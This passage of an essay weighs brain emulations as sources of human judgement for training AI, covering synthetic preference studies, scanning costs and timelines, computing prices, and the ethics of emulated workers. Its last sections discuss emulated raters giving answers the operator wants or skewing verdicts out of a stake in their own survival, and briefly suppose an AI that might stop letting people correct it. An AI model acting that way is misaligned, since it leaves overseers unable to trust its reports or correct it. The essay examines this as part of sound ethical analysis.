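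*DeDPO* (2026) reports an even better result for image-generation models. Once corrected for bias, training that relied heavily on synthetic preferences matched or beat training on human preferences alone.

Results are less encouraging when both kinds of data come out of the same budget. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, assumed that a human comparison costs $1.30, while a synthetic one cost them one or two cents. Synthetic data did at least as well as human data at every budget up to $1,000, but nearly all the benefit came from the first few hundred dollars. When they spent $13,000 on human comparisons, two of their three models beat the best result from synthetic data at being helpful chatbots, but none did at summarising text. Splitting the $13,000 between the two sources generally did worse than using the better one alone.

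One would expect the early plateau if the synthetic labels had passed on most of the information their source could provide, and Banerjee and colleagues offer a similar explanation. However, the study used a language model to judge the quality of the final systems, so it doesn't show how well either kind of data predicts people's own verdicts. Companies seem to think that human data still adds something. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that leading developers treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage, even though synthetic preferences do about as well in academic studies.

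Surveys show a smaller gain. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (Wei and Zhu, 2026) combined predictions with real answers to estimate averages for 83 questions on opinions and health. Statistical models trained on human answers made the surveys as precise as ones with 7% to 12% more respondents, and language models improved precision less. The method needs a much larger census file describing people the survey never reached, so the extra precision does not come from the survey answers alone.

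All these studies concern groups of people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) came closer to testing individuals. The researchers used synthetic data to work out the main ways in which preferences might differ, then asked 28 volunteers for 15 comparisons each to estimate their individual preferences. In 15 further comparisons, the volunteers preferred answers tailored to them over GPT-4o's ordinary answers 67% of the time. A few real judgements can evidently help a great deal once a model has learned the main ways in which preferences differ, but the volunteers supplied all the information about their own tastes.

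A decisive test would follow the same people for longer. Researchers could collect 200 judgements from each person, fit a simulated rater to those judgements, and have it label thousands of new cases. They would then train one reward model on the person's 200 judgements and another on those judgements plus the synthetic labels, and see which better predicted the person's judgements about unfamiliar subjects six months later. If both reward models started from the same language model as the simulated rater, the synthetic labels should add little, because they would contain little that the reward models lacked. Labels from an emulation of the person should still improve the predictions. If they did not, the scan would have missed whatever distinguishes that person's judgement from other people's.

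## Whether faithful emulations could come in time and at a bearable price

An emulation's labels could reveal things about a person that a simulated rater's could not, but nobody has yet built a faithful emulation of even a worm. To emulate a person, researchers would have to scan her brain to find out which cells connect to which, and how strongly. The scan would capture what is particular to her, but to run the emulation, they would also have to learn the rules by which brain cells respond to signals and change with experience.

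### Scanning a brain

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry its signals, and about 170 trillion synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Neuroscientists call a complete map of these connections a connectome. To make one, they preserve a dead brain with chemicals, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with electron microscopes, and have software trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes.

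Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, review progress on five species:

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped so far | What the best models do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | All of it, in about ten worms | Reproduce basic behaviours such as crawling |
| Zebrafish larva | 100,000 | Whole brain photographed, tracing under way | Reproduce some eye and swimming movements |
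| Fruit fly | 140,000 | The whole brain, in a male and a female | Predict activity during feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | Cover small regions |
| Human | 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain, mostly unchecked | Run simplified neurons with guessed wiring |

Checking the software's work has been the slowest step. In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Max Schons estimates the cost for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron, which would come to $86 trillion for a human brain. A tracing program from Google reduces the checking by a factor of about 80, but a human brain would still cost about $1 trillion. Schons says many experts expect software to take over nearly all of this work soon. Even then, he estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices for microscopes and storage.

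Electron microscopes also show shapes but very little chemistry. In *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, davidad argues that thinking is too fast for chemical signals to travel much further than the gap at a synapse, so the rest of the signalling must be electrical. Voltages in the brain exist only across cell membranes, so a scanner could ignore most of the brain's material. The missing chemistry could still matter, because membranes contain many proteins that respond to signals in different ways, and davidad bets that at least dozens of kinds are important. He was about 70% confident that these proteins would be a serious obstacle, and 30% confident that glia would be. Glia are the brain's other main type of cell and may also affect how neurons signal.

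Expansion microscopy could show some of this chemistry. Researchers soak the tissue in a gel that swells it to about 20 times its original width, so that ordinary light microscopes can see synapses and coloured tags can mark particular proteins. X-rays from a particle accelerator would be much faster and, by one estimate in the discussion, could image a human brain in about a year. But an X-ray scan can distinguish very few tags. Researchers could use X-rays if the size of a synapse is enough to reveal how it behaves, but they will probably have to use expansion microscopy if they also need to know its proteins.

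A 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, estimates that scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would cost roughly $100 billion. Expansion microscopy might cost $4 billion and require 16,000 microscopes working for a year, but only if someone can combine the fastest existing microscopes with the best existing way of preparing tissue. Storing the images for a year could add $2.4 billion at cloud prices, even after compression. The memo's author posts as djbinder, a username that belongs to a biosecurity researcher with a doctorate in physics on the Effective Altruism Forum.

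All these methods destroy the brain. If researchers later found they had failed to record an important protein, they could not scan that brain again. A developer could not update an emulation by scanning the same person ten years later, and would have to scan somebody new. Researchers could check whether an emulation agreed with the original person only by comparing its answers with those she gave before the scan.

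### Learning how neurons work

To learn the rules, researchers record neurons in living animals and adjust a model until it behaves the same way. Nobody has yet recorded 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The record for worms is about half, but less than a third when the worm is free to crawl, because it twists into shapes that current software can't follow. In mice it is about a million neurons, or a little over 1%.

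Recording every neuron in a living human brain would be far harder still, and Zanichelli and colleagues don't expect it in the foreseeable future. They propose studying small animals to learn how a brain's structure determines its activity, then using that knowledge to infer how a larger brain works from its structure alone. Nobody yet knows how to do this reliably.

Existing models are far from faithful emulations. In 2024, researchers at Berkeley published a model containing all 140,000 neurons in a fruit fly's brain. When they sent simulated sugar signals to its taste neurons, the resulting activity was reasonably close to that in real flies. But they had silenced most of the virtual brain so that it would not interfere, and the model could not fly, court or learn. According to djbinder, the most advanced model of a whole animal as of 2026 is BAAIWorm, which moves like a worm but also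 cannot learn, and does not represent any particular worm.

The closest anyone has come to simulating a human brain is a 2024 model from Fudan University in China. It ran 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120th of the speed of a living brain. The researchers guessed the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells. The model took ten hours to simulate about five minutes of brain activity, which is about as long as a person needs to compare two chatbot answers, although the model could not read them.

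Copying a mind by emulation would still require some understanding of it, because the first attempt would almost certainly behave wrongly and researchers would have to find out why. A participant in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* says they would check the program, then the scan, then the recordings, and finally ask whether they had left out some part of the brain that matters. He fears they would adjust parameters endlessly, because a flexible model can fit the recordings very well and still be wrong.

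One suggestion is to practise on organoids, small clumps of human brain tissue grown in a laboratory. Researchers could record an organoid's activity, then slice and scan it to see whether the scan predicts that activity. This would be a good test of the equipment and of how single neurons behave. But an organoid has no behaviour or memories to reproduce, so the test could not show whether a model had preserved what someone knows or cares about. As with inferring goals from actions, several mechanisms can fit the same evidence, and researchers need some understanding of how brains work to choose between them.

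### How long an emulation would stay faithful

For labelling, the most important gap in today's models is plasticity, which occurs on several timescales. Synapses strengthen or weaken briefly, for a fraction of a second to several seconds. Longer-lasting changes in strength develop over minutes to hours, and the brain grows new synapses and loses old ones over days to weeks.

Most current models, and most estimates of what a human emulation would require, leave out the brain's longer-lasting changes. djbinder expects such a model to behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes. It could follow a sentence, because continued neural activity and brief changes at synapses can preserve what has just happened. But nothing it read would leave a lasting trace, so it would soon lose track of what it was doing. A living brain also constantly adjusts its connections, and a model that can't do so may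 drift into activity that no living brain would produce.

How much this matters depends on the judgement:

| What the rater judges | Time | Slowest changes probably needed |
|---|---|---|
| Two short clips of a simulated robot | 4 seconds | Brief changes at synapses |
| Two answers from a chatbot | 5 minutes | Brief changes, perhaps some longer-lasting ones |
| A proposed change to a program | 2 hours | Longer-lasting changes in strength |
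| A difficult question in medical ethics | 1 month | Growth and loss of synapses |

A model with fixed synapses could probably judge the robot clips. It may even tolerate small errors, since patients who have lost large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak. It might be able to judge the chatbot answers too, although it would have to remember the first answer while reading the second.

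But living people already supply these judgements cheaply, and such a model could not complete a two-hour review. It would be more impaired than the amnesic patient H.M., who could still learn new movements, so his synapses must have been changing.

An operator could try resetting the emulation every few minutes and having it continue from notes it wrote before the reset. This might work for a review that breaks down into small checks, such as whether each function in a program handles an empty file. It would work less well for a question on which someone gradually changes her mind. A note such as "I now think the relatives have a right to know" would record her conclusion but could not restore the state of mind in which she found it convincing.

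Adding plasticity would mean learning how each type of neuron changes with experience. Microscopes that show synapses in enough detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't use them to follow a synapse over time. They could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and kill batches at different times to see how they had changed. According to djbinder, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million, and 100 million measurements would cost $5 to $10 billion. Nobody knows how many would be enough. Researchers might have to pay for this only once, not for each person scanned, because people seem to differ more in their wiring than in how their neurons change with experience.

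Getting the rules slightly wrong could be more dangerous than leaving them out. Drugs that act on the brain's chemistry, such as antidepressants and tranquillisers, can change how people respond emotionally or form memories. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might likewise resemble the original person but be a little more anxious or less able to learn. A supervisor would notice an emulated rater who seemed drunk but might miss one who was slightly too cautious, and every copy would have the same fault.

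Early emulations may not represent anyone in particular either. Schons expects researchers to combine data from many brains to fill the gaps, so he thinks the first models will be generic. A developer could ask a generic emulation to compare answers, but would learn little from its verdicts about how one person's values differ from another's. For that purpose, the emulation would have no clear advantage over a language model, which also predicts the average fairly well.

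### When they might arrive

Schons gives the most detailed timetable. He thinks researchers could produce an accurate emulation of a fruit fly or a zebrafish larva in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that succeeds, he expects the first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and the first human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later.

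His cost estimate also relies on progress that hasn't happened yet, since he puts the first human connectome alone at about $100 billion at today's prices. For a human connectome to cost $1 billion, researchers would have to map each neuron for about a cent, compared with about $100 per neuron now for small animals such as fruit flies.

Other forecasts cover a similar range. davidad hoped for human emulations before 2040 with unlimited funding. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that Anders Sandberg's median estimate for the technology's arrival is 2064. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* gives "a few decades", but it isn't independent evidence because it describes the report led by Schons, to which one of the institute's scientists contributed.

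Even the earliest of these dates may be too late. A developer training a chatbot this year can't wait until the 2040s. djbinder thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, will probably arrive within five to ten years. If so, developers will have to teach the first AGI systems what people value without help from emulations.

Powerful AI could then speed up brain research, but some steps would still take time. Neurons grown for experiments need one to three months to mature. djbinder estimates that learning the rules would take 3 to 12 months, testing the method on mice another 2 to 4, and scanning a human brain another 2 to 4. The whole project would probably take more than a year, or about six months if everything went right the first time. Schons is also sceptical of very large gains from AI, because the work has dozens of interdependent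 steps, many of which involve handling tissue.

Even on the fast timetable, an AI would need to be extremely capable before it could help produce emulated raters, so people would have to train it without them. The emulations could then help train its successors, and could help people correct its values later if it still let them.

A halt in AI development would give researchers more time. If governments stopped companies from building more powerful systems, researchers could use existing AI to finish the emulations. djbinder considers this the best case for investing in emulation, but gives only a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and a 10% chance that countries would then agree to a halt, or 1% for both. Spending $100 million now would bring emulations forward by only about nine days. These are one person's guesses, and someone who thought a long halt likely would reach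 a very different answer. If AI did not speed the research up much, the halt would have to last more than 20 years, until the late 2040s.

### What an emulated judgement would cost

Even after someone has scanned a person and learned the rules, the developer still has to pay for computing each time the emulation judges something. djbinder estimates that each emulation would need between 10,000 and 40,000 H100s, which are chips that NVIDIA designed for AI.

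The estimate starts from the figures that Zanichelli and colleagues compiled. Their more detailed model would update every synapse 10,000 times a second, which would take at least 400,000 chips. But neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second, so a program that updated a synapse only when a signal arrived could skip nearly all of this work. After that, the main limit is memory. The chips have to hold the current state of every synapse, which takes about 3.5 petabytes (3.5 million gigabytes), and each H100 holds 80 gigabytes:

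3,500,000 / 80 ≈ 44,000 chips

The central estimate is lower, at 20,000 chips, because it assumes that programmers can delete many of the weakest synapses. Nobody has shown that this would be safe in a detailed brain model, and some of those synapses might hold what makes one person's judgement different from another's. At $2 per chip per hour, the central estimate is $40,000 an hour, and the full range is $20,000 to $80,000.

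Running the emulation faster would reduce the cost per judgement, but djbinder puts the limit at about five times human speed. The model simulates the brain's activity in steps of 100 microseconds, and all the chips have to finish one step before any can begin the next. The calculation for each step takes about 11 microseconds. At five times human speed the chips have 20 microseconds per step, which leaves 9 for exchanging signals. At ten times human speed they would have only 10 microseconds, which isn't enough for the calculation.

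At twelve comparisons for each hour that the emulation experiences, the costs look like this:

| Rater | Cost per hour of judging | Five-minute comparison | Two-hour review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary living rater | $31 | $2.60 | $62 |
| Professional paid $200 an hour | $200 | $17 | $400 |
| Emulation at human speed | $40,000 | $3,300 | $80,000 |
| Emulation at five times human speed | $8,000 | $670 | $16,000 |

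Even at its fastest, the emulation costs 40 times as much as the professional and about 260 times as much as the ordinary rater. A language model can make the same comparison for about a cent.

There would also be very few emulations. djbinder uses a forecast that the world will have AI chips equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. One per cent of those chips could run 20 emulations. If the emulations worked at five times human speed without rest, they would put in 16,800 hours a week, the same as 420 full-time staff. The chips would cost $7 billion a year, whereas 420 professionals at $200 an hour would cost about $175 million.

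These figures rule out the most attractive uses of emulated raters for now. A thousand emulations making a million comparisons would take up half the world's AI chips and cost $3.3 billion, compared with $2.6 million for ordinary raters. A hundredfold speed-up is not feasible, and at five times human speed a two-hour review would still take 24 minutes. Having 20 copies of someone each spend a month thinking about a question in medical ethics would cost a hospital $115 million.

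Speed and repeatability might occasionally be worth such prices. For example, a government might pay $16,000 for a review it needed within half an hour. But a developer who only wanted more human judgement would hire more people.

### How firm the price is

Nobody has measured any of these computing costs on a working emulation. djbinder wrote the memo with help from the AI model Claude Opus 4.6, and says that the ideas are the author's own but that Claude wrote most of the appendices, which are less polished. Those appendices contain the detailed calculations behind the number of chips, the 16,000 microscopes and the cost of experiments on neurons. They also include the caveat that no published test shows how the synapse-skipping method would perform across tens of thousands of chips. If the method saved nothing, an emulation would need 400,000 to a million chips and cost $800,000 to $2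 million an hour.

AI also helped with the report the memo relies on. On the website *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, Zanichelli and colleagues say they used language models to search the literature, extract data and draft some sections, then checked everything themselves. Schons separately estimates that a model of a human brain would need about 20,000 graphics chips, even if its neurons were fairly simple. His agreement is only a weak check because he also led the report.

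Better hardware would help most if it had more memory. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell Ultra chip holds 288 gigabytes, so an emulation would need fewer than a third as many of these as H100s, though each costs more. If the cost of running an emulation halved every two years, an hour of judgement at five times human speed would cost the same as the $200 professional after about 11 years and the ordinary rater after about 16. Both would happen before the late 2040s.

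The objections about timing and price therefore do not fully apply at the same time. Emulations that arrived soon would be far too expensive for ordinary labelling, while those that arrived when Schons expects might cost less than a person. They would still have to compete with simulated raters, which would also be getting cheaper. Cheap computing would not make up for an emulation that judged differently from the person it was meant to copy.

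Distillation is another way to reduce the price. The operator would run the full emulation for a while and train a smaller network to reproduce what it does. The saving may be large, because one published estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's mental work is about a thousandth of what the detailed model would require. A thousandfold saving would bring $40,000 an hour down to $40.

But if the smaller network learned only from verdicts, it would just be a simulated rater trained on an unusually large set of examples. One emulation running at five times human speed could make 100,000 comparisons in about ten weeks for $67 million, while a living professional would take four years and cost $1.7 million. Either way, the network might still misjudge unfamiliar questions.

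Training the network on the emulation's internal activity would provide much more information and might preserve more of how the person thinks. djbinder guesses that this could capture the next few seconds of behaviour, but doubts it would capture how someone's beliefs develop over months or years. Teaching the network those changes might require running the full emulation for years of its own time, which would be expensive and might wrong the emulated person.

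### What would change the outlook

The most informative result in the next few years would come from an experiment on zebrafish larvae. Researchers could train one larva to avoid a coloured light, leave another untrained, scan both, and have a second team build the models without knowing which was which. If only the trained fish's model avoided the light, the scan would have preserved something an individual had learned. If both models could then learn a new task at the same rate as living fish, and still behaved normally several days later, their plasticity rules would be roughly right for that species. Success would not guarantee the same for a human brain, which has nearly a million times as many neurons, but it would make Schons's date of the late 2040s much more believable. If well-funded teams kept failing despite complete maps and good recordings, they would most likely be leaving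 out something important.

It would also be useful to learn whether researchers can infer enough about how a synapse behaves from its size. If they can, X-rays could replace much slower scanning methods. If they instead need to identify hundreds of proteins, as Schons fears they might, even his later dates could be too early.

A developer could buy deliberative judgements at $40 an hour, in quantities that living people could not supply, if a distilled emulation proved faithful enough to the full one. It would have to agree with the full emulation about as often as the full emulation agreed with itself, on two-hour reviews of subjects missing from its training.

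## Whether emulated people may be used as a source of judgements

An emulation that judges like a person may also suffer like one. A hospital might want an emulated woman to weigh a dying patient's wishes against his family's fears. She could hardly do this as the original woman would if the scan had missed whatever made the original care about them. The more faithful the emulation, the more useful its judgements are and the harder it is to treat it as equipment. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Anders Sandberg says that if emulation is possible at all, it seems plausible that an emulation could have a mind and moral rights.

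### What alignment does to Emma

*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) explores the problem through a story set in 2080, in which a company called OpenMind builds an emulation named Emma from scans of thousands of volunteers. She starts as an average of their brains, too muddled to have beliefs, and engineers adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of millions of years. Once she can think clearly, they trick her into believing she has escaped, to see what she would do. They erase her memory when she chooses badly, make her anxious or afraid when she has unwanted thoughts, and then sell copies of her.

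Bradley and Saad list ten ways in which OpenMind plausibly wrongs Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many versions of her, makes her suffer, deceives her, brainwashes her, watches her constantly, exploits her labour, confines her, stunts her abilities and gives her no political voice. To align such a system ethically, which they don't claim is impossible, a developer would have to avoid or justify every one of these wrongs. It would also have to show that it had not overlooked others, such as forms of suffering that no human can imagine.

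An emulated rater would escape some of this treatment. OpenMind brainwashes Emma to give her the company's goals, but changing a rater's values would defeat the purpose of scanning her. A good emulation of one person should also be coherent from the start. However, engineers would probably make many faulty versions first, some of them confused or frightened. The question of how to treat emulations would come up even earlier, with emulated fish and mice. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people treat virtual animals.

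Cost offers some protection for now. At $8,000 per hour of an emulation's experience, a million years of Emma's training would cost $70 trillion. But if the price halved every two years until 2080, the same training would cost about $500,000.

### What a person could agree to before the scan

Bradley and Saad argue that Emma's consent can't justify her treatment, because OpenMind has to shape her mind before she can consent, and deceives her about what is happening. They also think consent requires stronger evidence when the treatment benefits somebody else. For example, doctors check a patient's consent more carefully when she is donating a kidney to a stranger than when she is having a routine operation for herself.

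A volunteer rater is in a better position because she is an adult who can read the terms before anyone scans her. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, quotes a respondent saying that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would still express enthusiasm. That is plausible for the first hour, but after a month the emulation would know what the work was like, which the volunteer did not know when she signed. Medical researchers let volunteers withdraw from a study partly because people learn things during it. Prior consent might therefore allow an operator to start an emulation, but not to keep it working after it asks to stop.

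Suppose a woman agrees that 1,000 copies of her may work for two years. All of them would remember agreeing, but if one refused to continue, the willingness of the other 999 would not make it right to force her. A Gizmodo article on Sandberg's views also raises the danger of bootlegged copies. A thief would ignore the woman's terms, so they would not protect those copies in practice.

It is also unclear how much more a thousand copies matter morally than one. *Replication Ethics* (2017) considers the ethical weight of several emulations of one brain, assuming that they are conscious and preserve the original's identity. If copies with exactly the same experiences count as one person, copying adds little to the harm. But a developer learns most by giving the copies different questions, which makes their experiences differ.

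Resetting an emulation after a two-hour review would erase two hours of memories. Patients already agree to sedatives with a similar effect, so a volunteer could reasonably agree to this. If she were reset after a month's thought about a hard case in medical ethics, she would lose much more, including conclusions she had worked for and perhaps friendships with other copies.

Resetting also makes it harder to obtain informed consent. If the operator resets the emulation every night and asks her permission every morning, she will always answer as someone who has never done the job. One remedy would be to let a copy work for a month without resets and then tell the others honestly what the job was like.

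Deleting a copy may be much worse than resetting one, or hardly different. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013) suggests that deleting an emulation seems "at worst like property damage" if other copies exist, because someone could restore it from a backup. But Bradley and Saad think that deleting a copy can destroy a distinct person. The backup argument works only if the backup includes everything the copy has experienced, so a backup made before a month of deliberation could not restore the person who had deliberated.

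The operator could save every copy's latest state, but Bradley and Saad point out that this creates more emulations to look after and that someone could still delete them later. A volunteer could agree in advance to have her copies deleted, as she might refuse life-saving treatment in advance. But a patient who asks for treatment can overrule her earlier refusal, and a copy who asked to go on living would have a similar claim.

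An emulation who worked without rest would not necessarily become exhausted. OpenMind often returns Emma to an earlier, more productive state instead of letting her sleep. Her copies would never be tired, but they would never have an evening off either. People accept hard months on an oil rig because they can go home afterwards, and a volunteer who agreed to similar work might not realise that her copies would never get that time off.

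Proper rest would be expensive because the operator pays for computing while the emulation sleeps. If she worked 40 hours of each 168-hour week, every hour of work would cost 4.2 times as much. A two-hour review at five times human speed would then cost $67,000 instead of $16,000. Bradley and Saad doubt that companies would pay for good treatment, since most shoppers buy cheaper meat even when they could buy meat from animals that had better lives.

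Running fast could also isolate her. Gizmodo asks whether an emulation has a right to live in real time so that it can take part properly in society. If she ran at five times human speed, an hour's phone call with her husband would last five hours for her unless the operator slowed her down.

Some raters would also have to look at disturbing material, such as descriptions of torture that a chatbot should refuse to write. A living rater may remember them for years, whereas an operator could reset an emulation afterwards. But the emulation would still suffer while reading, and the operator could make every copy read the worst material for the first time. Bradley and Saad argue that a benefit to one person doesn't repair a wrong done to another, so giving other copies a pleasant life would not make up for this suffering. A volunteer could agree to see specified kinds of material if she could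 stop at any time. There would be little reason to use emulations for most of this work, though, because AI judges already handle questions of harm.

Distilling an emulated person into a model that takes less computation to run could be hard to justify even if nobody had to look at anything disturbing. Collecting the training data might require running her through years of experience. Even 100,000 five-minute comparisons would take 8,300 hours, or nearly a year without sleep. The distilled model might then spare other copies of her from doing the work, but if it reproduced her inner life along with her judgements, it could raise the same moral questions.

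### Whether there would be anyone to harm

Some philosophers and scientists think that consciousness requires biology, or at least hardware very different from an ordinary computer. On these views, an emulation could feel nothing and still give exactly the verdicts a person would give, and copying or deleting it would harm nobody. Asking the emulation would not settle the matter, because a faithful emulation of a woman who believed she was conscious would insist that it was conscious whether or not that was true.

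Bradley and Saad find the arguments for these views weak. They cite a 2020 survey in which 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, while 22% rejected or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness researchers, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% thought they could not. Both surveys were about machines in general, and someone could reasonably think consciousness more likely in a machine that copies a brain's structure. But the results are opinions from fields that have no agreed test for consciousness.

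Bradley and Saad think it is reasonable to assign a probability of at least 50% to an emulation like Emma being conscious and having moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable to assign a probability below 1% to her interests mattering about as much as a human's. They argue that even 1% is enough to require a justification, given how many lifetimes of experience her training involves.

Labelling would involve much less experience. A million five-minute comparisons would fill about 10,400 eight-hour shifts. If the operator resets the emulation after each shift, a 1% chance that the emulated person matters as much as a human gives an expected loss of 104 forgotten days if a reset only makes her forget the day, or 104 deaths if it ends a person's life.

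Raising the probability from 1% to 50% would multiply either figure by 50. But a death that takes away 40 years is a loss nearly 15,000 times as large as a forgotten day. Anyone deciding whether the work is acceptable would therefore need to think hardest about what a reset does to a person.

Switching to simulated raters may not avoid the moral problem. *AI Welfare Risks* argues that near-future AI systems may have welfare and that reinforcement learning could harm them, and Bradley and Saad extend their argument to the successors of today's language models. The case for protecting a simulated rater seems weaker than for an emulated person, because the rater doesn't copy the structure of a brain we know to be conscious. Bradley and Saad accept that moral status is harder to judge in a less human mind, but this also makes unfamiliar harms harder to rule out.

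### Whether willing emulations could do the work

People rate chatbot answers for a living, and many would presumably be offended if told they shouldn't be allowed to. An emulated person who enjoyed the work, had time off and could stop whenever she liked might be no worse off than they are. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018) is optimistic about having many fast copies of one person work on a problem, with goals that the original valued. However, it also says that an emulated human brain without emotions is difficult to imagine.

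Bradley and Saad discuss a stranger example of a willing worker, an imaginary conscious spacecraft called Sun Probe, whose designers make it long to fly into the sun and send back data. They argue that even if building Sun Probe were acceptable, this would not excuse OpenMind, which has to put Emma through a long and harmful process to make her willing. They also think it may be wrong to create someone whose deepest wish is to sacrifice herself for something trivial, or to deny her the chance to reconsider her values.

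An emulation of a volunteer avoids much of this objection, because the volunteer became willing in the course of an ordinary life. But the emulation's work would still have to be worth doing. Someone who had cared about medicine for years might be satisfied with spending a month on a hospital's policy, but probably not with spending it comparing two chatbots' holiday itineraries.

IEET's *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically* suggests that an ethics committee could consent on a digital mind's behalf to being created, since nobody can consent to being born. That may answer the objection to creating the mind, but it doesn't answer the objections to how the operator uses the mind afterwards, just as deciding to have a child doesn't entitle parents to send the child out to work.

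Present-day working conditions are a poor guide to those of emulated workers. The communications expert bianet interviewed lost pay when she worked too slowly, but she could still talk to a journalist, sleep at night and look for another job. An emulation could do these things only if the operator allowed it. Bradley and Saad argue that paying an emulation the market wage would not be enough to make the arrangement fair, because the emulation would have no proper chance to seek other work.

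Bradley and Saad distrust two arguments that a developer might make in reply, that better judgements would make AI safer for billions of people and that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first. People have often used the greater good to excuse atrocities against outsiders, and a race gets worse when every company cites it as a reason to cut corners. Necessity is an especially weak excuse for using emulated people to make routine comparisons, which living people can supply for $2.60 each, but would be more persuasive for deliberative judgements that nobody could obtain in any other way.

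### How treatment could change the verdicts

A developer who cares only about good data still has reason to treat emulated raters well. The woman who was scanned formed her opinions while she had a home, a family and little to fear from giving an unpopular answer. A copy of her who expects the operator to delete raters with unusual opinions has a reason to give the answers the operator seems to want. The copy's judgements may then reflect the operator's values more than the woman's.

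Poor treatment could make an emulated person afraid, and copies with the same fears would probably distort their judgements in the same direction, so using more copies would only reinforce the distortion. If poor treatment only made the person careless, the developer could measure the damage and perhaps make up for it with more comparisons.

The emulated person might also have a personal interest in the answer. Suppose she has to compare two replies about whether companies should be free to delete emulations. The person she was copied from could consider this as an outsider, but her own survival is at stake. This bias could also affect her judgements on related subjects, such as how far an AI should obey its owner.

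The operator might try to prevent this by hiding her situation from her. OpenMind finds that Emma does many bureaucratic tasks best when she thinks she has just returned from a nice holiday. A rater who believed she was still in her old office might judge more as the original did, but the operator would have to deceive her. She could agree to some deception before the scan, as volunteers in psychology experiments do. But she would remember agreeing, and might suspect a trick every time she seemed to wake up at home.

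The essay *Understand, align, cooperate* argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems also protect people. A right to refuse work could protect both here, because a rater who can refuse safely has less reason to give false answers. The operator could also promise that no verdict would affect how long a copy runs, and let an outsider check that it kept the promise.

The developer could compare a well-treated copy's answers with those the volunteer gave before the scan, to find out whether the copy's situation had changed her judgement. If the two disagreed only about the rights of emulations, self-interest would be one explanation. But the copy might also have learned something about being an emulation that the original could not have known, and the developer would have to decide which of them to believe.
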